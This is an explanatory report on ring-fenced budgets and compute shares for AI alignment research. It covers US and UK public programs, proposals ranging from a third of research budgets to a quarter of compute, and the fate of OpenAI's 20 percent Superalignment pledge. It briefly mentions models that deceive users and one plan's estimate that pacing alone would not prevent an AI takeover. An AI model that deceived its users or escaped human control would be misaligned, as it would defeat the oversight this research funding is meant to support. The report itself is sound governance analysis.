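# Reserved budgets and compute shares for alignment research in public AI programs

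## What a reserved safety share is and what public AI programs spend now

A reserved safety share is a rule that sets aside part of an AI program's money or computing power for research on making AI safe. The program might be a grant scheme, a government laboratory or, in the most ambitious proposals, a national effort to build very powerful AI. The rule is a form of ring-fencing, an ordinary budgeting practice in which resources reserved for one purpose may not be used for another.

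Which research counts toward a reserved safety share depends on how a few terms are defined. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks such as writing code or working for days without help. Safety research reduces the harm that AI systems may do. It includes evaluation, or testing what a system can do and how it behaves, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a system when it produces an answer. Alignment research is one part of safety research. The UK government described it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) as work to make advanced AI dependably do what people mean it to do, with no harmful surprises. Checking whether a chatbot would help someone grow a pathogen is safety research but probably not alignment research, while training a model to stop deceiving its users is both.

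Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. A common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip working for one hour. Safety researchers need compute as well as funding to run experiments on large models, so some funders provide both. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, offered grants of up to £1 million alongside £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud computers, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

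### Three forms of reservation

A reservation can be a fixed sum, a fixed share of some total (the base), or a minimum that rises as the AI systems become more capable. Suppose a program spends $100 million a year, including $10 million on safety research. The table shows what happens to the safety money if the total halves or doubles.

| Form of reservation | Total halves to $50M | Total stays at $100M | Total doubles to $200M |
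| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sum of $10M | $10M (20%) | $10M (10%) | $10M (5%) |
| Fixed share of 10% | $5M | $10M | $20M |
| Rising minimum, before the systems pass a capability test (10%) | $5M | $10M | $20M |
| Rising minimum, after they pass it (20%) | $10M | $20M | $40M |

The fixed sum, which doesn't fall when the program's budget is cut, becomes a smaller share of the budget as it grows. If the budget doubled every year for four years, to $1.6 billion, the same $10 million would be about 0.6 percent of it.

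A fixed share rises and falls with the program's budget, so if the budget is halved, the safety team could lose half its staff in the middle of a project. The base for the share must also be defined clearly enough that two people would calculate the same total. If safety gets 10% of a $100 million "AI research" budget, an official who moves $40 million of chip purchases to another heading reduces the safety money from $10 million to $6 million without announcing any cut to safety.

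The rising minimum responds to budget changes just as a fixed share does, but it can also increase safety money in a year when the total doesn't grow. This happens when the systems pass an agreed test, such as finishing a month of a skilled engineer's work unaided. Somebody has to run that test, and the program's managers would have a reason to put it off, because with a $200 million total, a pass moves $20 million to safety from everything else.

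Drafters can combine a fixed amount with a percentage. "Ten million dollars or 10 percent, whichever is larger" reserves $10 million of a $50 million budget and $20 million of a $200 million budget. The same formula works for compute measured in GPU-hours, but a reservation set in dollars buys more or fewer hours as prices change. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys 5 million hours; at $4, it buys 2.5 million.

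### The life of public money

In the United States, public money usually goes through four stages. Authorization is a law that sets up a program and often caps what Congress may give it. Appropriation is a separate law that lets the agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose during a stated period. In obligation, the agency commits the money, for example by signing a contract or awarding a grant. Expiry comes at the end of the period, when the agency can no longer commit whatever is left. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, and work on different years' budgets overlaps. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed Congress working on the 2027 budget in June while officials prepared the request for 2028. A safety share can fail at any of the four stages, and the later ones attract less attention than the first.

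### CAISI and US federal research

The federal body closest to a safety research agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following President Trump's order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, which is described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2026 and 2027 budget papers use the older name.

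CAISI's budget is small. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House of Representatives wrote that Congress had last appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* gives the CAISI figure as "up to" $10 million. That wording sets a maximum, so the funding would not count as a ring-fence, which requires a minimum.

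The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million (slightly above the figure in the other sources) to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, under a plan set out by Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of that laboratory money would rise from about 1.3 percent to about 3.8 percent, partly because the total would shrink. Not all of the $28 million would go to safety research. Alongside tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, the plan has CAISI analyzing Chinese models and promoting the worldwide adoption of American AI.

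A separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he conceded nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. An advocate of a percentage could cite this uncertainty in favor of one, since it would adjust automatically, but the percentage chosen would be just as much of a guess.

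Besides its money trouble, the center has had problems that a guaranteed budget would not have fixed. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research of all kinds, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The AI portion is harder to determine because agencies fund AI work from budgets for medicine, energy, weapons and farming as well as computer science. Someone has to add it up program by program and decide each time what counts as AI. A law that reserved a share of "federal AI research" would require this every year.

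### The Genesis Mission, and a third of $5 billion

The Genesis Mission has received the largest recent pledge of federal money for AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. It began at the Department of Energy and now involves more than 15 agencies. In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission, in the form of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

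Some AI researchers want governments to reserve a one-third share for safety. That share of the White House's $5 billion pledge would be about $1.67 billion, which is 167 times CAISI's $10 million and about twice what NIST's laboratory programs received in fiscal 2026. The comparison with CAISI somewhat overstates the pledge, because CAISI's figure is for one year and the White House gave no period for the $5 billion. Spread over five years, a third would be about $333 million a year, or still 33 times CAISI's budget.

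So a one-third rule would set aside far more than the US government now spends on its AI testing center. But it would be odd to reserve a third of this pledge for alignment. The White House says the money is for finding the causes of chronic disease, treating childhood cancers, planning the electricity grid, designing materials and weapon components, searching more than 150 petabytes of space data, and tracing nuclear debris to its source. The pledge funds these uses of AI in science, not frontier AI development (work on the most capable general systems), which private companies mostly pay for. Moving a third of it to alignment would take money from cancer and energy research and leave spending on frontier capabilities unchanged.

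It also isn't clear how much of the $5 billion is new money. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall. Some of it may depend on later appropriations. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Energy Department is putting in over $250 million for research awards, and the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from a later year.

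The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that outside partners have promised more than $800 million on top. Part of that may arrive as services. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in AI tokens (units of use of its models) and cloud credits. A drafter would have to decide in advance whether a gift like that belongs in the base.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain spends more on this than the United States does. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organization that tests leading AI systems before release and conducts and funds research on making them safer. Burke put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million (about $161 million) in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without stating over how many years.

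That is a fixed sum. The same package included a further £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, so the safety body got twice as much new money as the fund. No rule required that ratio, and nothing in the announcement would preserve it in the next budget.

The clearest example of public funding specifically for alignment is AISI's Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government announced that the fund had reached £27 million and would support about 60 projects in 8 countries, an average of about £450,000 each. Much of the money comes from outside the government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies.

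In the same announcement, the government said a second round would open that summer. On its website for *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, but it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who had planned around the second round had no reserved budget to cite, though the institute may have had good reasons for the change.

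### Whether anyone is building AGI as a state project

A state AGI project would be a government-run or government-controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. As of early December 2026, no government has publicly said it runs one.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission offered no specific investment strategies, Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a project started by the US government that would pool private compute and spend a share of the economy on compute similar to what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon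 program took at their peaks.

The Genesis Mission has the first feature but, so far, neither of the others. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force for coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry, though its name suggests a closer match (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Government ownership is still debated. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against it in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for it at the end of October.

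China's efforts are harder to assess. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, The Decoder's article on the commission's 2024 report, described many efforts there to develop advanced models, some led by the state and others seemingly private. State backing for several developers is different from a single state project, but public sources would not reveal a secret project in any country.

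Advocates have practical reasons to want the safety share set when such a project is founded. At that point nobody's job or machine time depends on the reserved part. Reserving a third for safety five years later would mean taking chips away from teams already using them, probably while a rival country seemed to be catching up. A share also grows with the project, unlike a fixed sum. If a project starts at $1 billion with $300 million for safety and grows to $16 billion, the fixed sum falls to under 2 percent of the budget, while a 30 percent share grows to $4.8 billion. Pooling compute under one authority would also make the total that the share is taken from much easier to count than it is now, with the chips spread across private companies.

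The objection is that the founders would set the share when they knew least about what it should be. Alignment might need far more than a third once the systems became dangerous, or there might be too few capable researchers in the early years to spend a third well. The rising minimum is one way to address the first problem but does little about the second. United States law also limits how firmly a founding act could fix the share, because Congress can amend its earlier laws, and an act that only authorizes the project would leave the actual sums to each year's appropriations.

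## The proposals, from a third of research budgets to a quarter of compute

Researchers proposed the best-known figure, a third of research budgets, in October 2023, a few months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety work. The main proposals of 2026 would reserve compute instead of money, and most of their writers also want to slow capability research.

Any such proposal needs to specify the share to reserve, the budget or compute it is taken from, who must comply, what counts as safety, and how the rule will be enforced. Most are clear about the share but vague about at least one of the others.

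### A third of research budgets

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their own AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". The paper lists five technical problems, including understanding a model's inner workings and detecting hazardous abilities early, but a funder could probably also count a study of discrimination by hiring software as "ethical use".

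The paper gives little argument for the figure. It describes a third as comparable to what these organizations spend on capabilities. That could be true only if capability research also got about a third and the rest went to something else. If the budget covers only safety and capability research, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capability. Economic models of the right share came later, in papers such as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

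The 24 authors wanted many of their other requests to be legally binding. They asked regulators to require model registration and to hold developers liable for foreseeable harms, and they wanted governments to be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. But they proposed no deadline, auditor or penalty for the one-third share.

*Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. The revision kept the one-third share and addressed the same companies and funders, but it assigned the money to a longer list of research problems as well as to safety and ethical use. The list now included resilience, meaning defenses against AI-enabled threats such as cyberattacks. A funder could therefore get closer to a third by counting cybersecurity research, without spending more on alignment.

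A second document from October 2023 used the same fraction. Scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published their statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They call on leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and on government agencies to commit at least the same proportion to academic and non-profit research on safety and governance. Read literally, the government share would cover a law professor's work on AI treaties but not the testing that CAISI or Britain's AISI does in-house.

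The English and Chinese texts also differ slightly. In English, the developers' third is for "AI safety", which could include the cost of running safety filters on a product. The Chinese text specifies AI safety *research*, so a company could reach a third more cheaply under the English wording.

The two documents provide less independent support for the number than they appear to, because six of the statement's 19 signatories also co-wrote the paper. The Chinese signatories matter more politically. They include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They signed as individuals, and the statement did not bind any government.

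### A quarter of compute, if the company publishes the work

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development, or control its speed. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the options tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

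One option sets two minimums for how each company uses its compute. In the example figures, at least 70 percent would go to running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including training more capable models. With only the safety minimum, a company could put the other 75 percent into capability research.

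The publication requirement replaces a definition of safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it had released all the code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to judge whether each project was about safety. A company could use its 25 percent to look for faster training methods, but its competitors would get them free. This seems a clever way to avoid the hard problem of defining safety research. However, it depends heavily on the exceptions, because nobody should publish some safety results, such as a reliable way of getting weapons advice out of a model.

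Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure AI capabilities and adjust the minimum percentages accordingly, which makes their proposal similar to the rising minimum. They also consider compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk. They would prefer a rule that sets a maximum level of risk (their example is less than 1 percent existential risk a month) and has outside assessors enforce it, but this would take longer to prepare.

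### A cap on capability research

The same group's November 2026 plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would instead limit the share of compute that goes to capability research and let companies move the rest to other uses. Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with a hypothetical company before and after a 20 percent cap.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
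| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap frees 46 points of compute, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to the research category that includes safety. A cap doesn't guarantee even those 7, since a company could comply by selling all the freed capacity. But the cap also shrinks total research, so in this example non-capability work rises from about 6 percent of research compute to about 35 percent. That is close to the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, though as a share of total compute it is less than half of the August plan's 25 percent.

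The two plans would also classify some projects differently. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. If a company found a training method that made its model both more honest and better at coding, published work on that method would count toward the safety minimum under the August plan but against the capability allowance under the November plan. The stricter rule is harder to game, but it discourages safety research that also makes models more useful, and much alignment work may do that.

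Enforcement depends on "verified compute allocation disclosure", a regular, audited report of how a developer divides its compute. In the fuller version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log and classify every job and publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs something similar, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

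Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A 25 percent share of the same compute would be about four times as much. The increase would be larger if the 25 percent applied to all compute, including what is used to serve customers. The estimate covers one week, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the company said it would expect its numbers to shift if developers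 coordinated on pacing.

### A quarter of compute at 205 points, and the nuclear comparison

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) makes a milder demand. Companies would commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as models improve further. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and AI that outperforms top human experts is expected at about 210 in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project.

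The 25 percent would arrive very late, and ptd concedes that it is "obviously, not enough". The case for it is political, since companies might agree to it and it would set a precedent for stricter measures. The headline demand doesn't specify what the 25 percent is a share of or what counts as safety. For enforcement, ptd would accept either voluntary commitments or government pressure on companies.

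The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power, where, in ptd's account, safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost at the low end. The comparison has some appeal because nuclear power is dangerous and heavy safety spending is normal there. But that money buys equipment and procedures for one plant, such as backup cooling, that engineers already know how to build. The nearest AI equivalent is the cost of safeguards on a finished product, like the misuse classifiers in Larsen and Dean's example. Alignment research is an attempt to find methods that don't exist yet, so a better comparison would be reactor-safety research as a share of all nuclear research.

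The nuclear percentage is also the share of costs that resulted when builders met regulators' safety standards, not a quota. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that American safety rules grew rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s and that builders sometimes had to redo work halfway through construction. It finds the effect of the rules hard to separate from that of bad management and design decisions, and says nobody knows whether the additional regulation was cost-effective. If so, what the industry spent on safety doesn't show how much it should have spent.

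The 205-point trigger rests on a second nuclear comparison. ptd uses a figure of about $700 billion for the damage from Chernobyl. It considers the most damaging AI attack so far to be the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did roughly $3–6 billion in damage. The strongest public model at the time scored 169 on the index. A 5-point rise in the index used to go with a doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete, and ptd treats each such rise as a doubling of danger. Getting from $3–6 billion to $700 billion takes seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which puts the trigger between 203 and 208.

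The post calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the trigger is very sensitive to it. If 5 points quadruple the danger, the same arithmetic gives a trigger of 186 to 189. If they multiply it by 1.5, the trigger is 228 to 236, well past the point where AI would outperform the experts. The nuclear comparison supports an earlier date than this rule sets. A utility pays for a reactor's containment before turning the reactor on, whereas this rule would start the full safety share at about the level where a Chernobyl-sized loss becomes possible.

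### Moving resources after a risk threshold

A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, responds to the same employees' letter. It proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, set thresholds for them, and leave the resources for that research alone until it passes a threshold. The government would then encourage companies to shift compute and staff from the risky activity to safety and resilience, or to wider use of existing AI.

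This definition of pacing contains no percentage and relies on incentives. It also treats moving compute to wider use as just as acceptable as moving it to safety, so a company could respond to an alarming result by selling more of its existing product. IFP favors waiting because it considers the benefits of better AI, such as new cures, too large to delay for a risk that may not appear. The drawback is that safety teams can't absorb a large number of chips all at once. Researchers need time to design experiments worth running, and waiting for a threshold might leave them very little.

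IFP does want Congress to set one fixed minimum now, at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a testing agency. That is about eight times CAISI's last appropriation and three times the administration's request for 2027. The minimum isn't tied to how much anyone spends on building AI.

Set side by side, the proposals differ more in their bases and definitions than in their numbers.

| Proposal | Number | Base | Who must comply | What counts | Enforcement |
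| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 1/3 | AI R&D budget | Major tech companies, public funders | Safety and ethical use | None |
| CHAI statement | At least 1/3 | AI R&D spending | Leading developers, government agencies | Safety; for governments, outside safety and governance research | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | 25%, beside 70% for customers | Company compute | US AI companies | Published work | Auditors inside companies |
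| Larsen and Dean | Cap on capability research, e.g. 15% | Company compute | AI companies | No safety minimum | Audited disclosure |
| ptd | 25% at 205 points, then rising | Compute, otherwise unspecified | AI companies | "Safety" | Commitments or government pressure |
| IFP | None | Resources in risky research | Frontier companies | Safety, resilience or wider use | Incentives after a threshold |

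### What designs for a state AGI project say

These proposals are for companies and existing funders. Designs for a single government AGI project give a drafter less to copy. The US-China commission's Manhattan Project proposal had neither an investment strategy nor a safety share. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international version, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The abstract calls it "safety-focused" but doesn't give a percentage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" devoted entirely to safety research, so the question of a share hardly arises.

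Lifland and colleagues come closest to giving a number. They consider their domestic options promising for an international agreement too, with some changes. The 25 percent for safety would need a large change, because a state project might have no outside customers, and the 70 percent reserved for them would then be free for other uses. In the August plan, safety gets 25 of the 30 percentage points that customers don't use, or 83 percent. If a drafter copied only "25 percent for safety" into a founding act, 75 percent would be left for capability research, compared with 5 percent in the original plan.

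### The rival who reserves nothing

The main political objection to these proposals is that a country or company that reserves compute for safety will fall behind one that doesn't. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the size of the share. Suppose two countries start with equal compute and double it every year. If one reserves a fraction *s* for safety and the other puts everything into capabilities, the first is behind by log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) years of compute growth. That is about five months for a quarter, seven months for a third, and more than four years for the August plan, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.

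This arithmetic overstates the loss because it assumes that safety research contributes nothing to capabilities. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which could make a five-month lag grow. People who expect that acceleration have the most reason both to want safety research and to fear falling behind.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He still wants to slow down while the United States seeks coordination with China and keeps its export controls. His five principles for legislation include speed limits and embedded evaluators, but not a reserved safety share.

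Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and less advanced methods to steal. This argument holds to the extent that China's progress depends on copying. It would fail for a rival with good ideas and enough chips of its own. The August plan's publication rule would also give that rival a quarter of the American companies' computing work.

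IFP proposes lengthening the US lead. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. It also says policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. Whether the United States could delay by five months and stay ahead depends on whether its lead is closer to a year or a month, and the two sides of this debate often disagree about that.

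The remaining reply is to have both sides reserve the same share. The Chinese signatures on the 2023 statement suggest that the idea has some support among scientists in China. But each government would want proof that the other was complying. A UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could check now or soon, partly because compute is measurable and few companies have much of it. Compute is also contested, according to the brief, because some countries already restrict exports of the hardware. Checking a safety share would be more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would have to see which jobs the chips were running. In a state AGI project, those jobs would be among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

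## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the problem. Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

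OpenAI states the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening lines, it introduces the team and promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeats the figure, adds the words "over the next four years", and says the compute is for solving superintelligence alignment.

"To date" limits the base to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later would add nothing to the reserved amount. "Secured" is less clear, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the base larger than the fleet then running. The company didn't give the size of the base, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much compute it had pledged.

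Shorter versions of the pledge, including the South China Morning Post's, soon left out the words "to date", which had limited it. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a policy-tracking service's copy of an OpenAI safety page of uncertain date, gives the figure as "20% of our compute". A researcher deciding whether to join the team could easily have expected it to get a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

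### Refused requests and the end of the team

On May 21, 2024, Fortune published the first detailed account of how much compute the team received. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. It had to rely on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and the leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

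OpenAI researchers who needed extra chips between the quarterly meetings could ask for "flex" compute. The sources said executives also routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune.

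The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute problems started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favor. Altman returned within days after a staff revolt, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the problems got worse after that, and the team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had the problems from the beginning. If the five are right, the reservation depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. The other account is worse for the pledge, because it means the team was short of chips even while Sutskever, a cofounder with a board seat,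 was leading it.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs and others their equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that the company had never taken back shares this way and was changing the paperwork. Leike's posts, written under his own name, support the anonymous sources on the shortage, but the passages Kahn quotes don't include a percentage.

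OpenAI described the end of the team as a reorganization. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a joint statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces. They wrote that "there's no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems toward testing models under development.

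There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across other teams, since those who work alongside the people training a model may notice problems earlier and find it easier to get fixes adopted. Some of the alignment work also continued. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But he estimated that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Once the researchers were spread out, it also became much harder to compare their compute with the pledged 20 percent.

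### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for a total of 20, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The table shows these readings for a company whose compute triples every year, a growth rate chosen for illustration. Its compute in July 2023 is set at 100 units, and each entry is the reserved compute as a share of the company's total compute that year.

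| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | All four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet in each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 fleet in each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of that fleet for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

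Many people thought OpenAI had promised the top row. Safety would get 10 times as much compute over the four years under that reading as under the second row, and 40 times as much as under either of the last two. OpenAI's wording is consistent with every row except the top one.

Tripling was close to the actual rate. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth in OpenAI's computing power higher, at around fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. At that rate the second row of the table would end at 0.3 percent.

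If OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 was close to the figure for that year, the pledge covered about 40 megawatts. By 2025, that amount was roughly 2 percent of the company's capacity.

Tying the pledge to the 2023 fleet also suited the team's own plan poorly. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Such a plan needs most of its compute late, which is a fair argument for holding some back in the first year. But by the time the automated researcher was ready, a fifth of the 2023 fleet would be very small compared with the compute the company was using to make its models more capable.

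### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter to Altman published in July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They left out the original limit to compute that OpenAI had secured by the time of the pledge. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did *not* plan to honor the pledge, so the company could answer yes without giving a number.

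OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period", and that it continued to uphold this commitment. It added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. It did not say how much compute safety work had received. In a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces, Altman also described the pledge as at least 20 percent for safety efforts "across the entire company", but he did not mention that it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured.

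The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so a shortfall in the team's allocation doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. However, those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which the announcement described as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products, misuse, bias and other risks. Under the 2024 wording, compute for that existing work, such as filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT, could also count toward the pledge.

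OpenAI could also argue that it still has time to keep the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement set no minimum for any year before then. Using the figures in the last row of the table, the company could still catch up by spending about 0.6 percent of its compute in the final year. That would satisfy the pledge's wording, but it wouldn't have helped the researchers whose requests the company turned down in 2023 and 2024.

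### The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent

The first published estimate of the team's actual share appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger thezvi quotes its passages on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers thought OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this.

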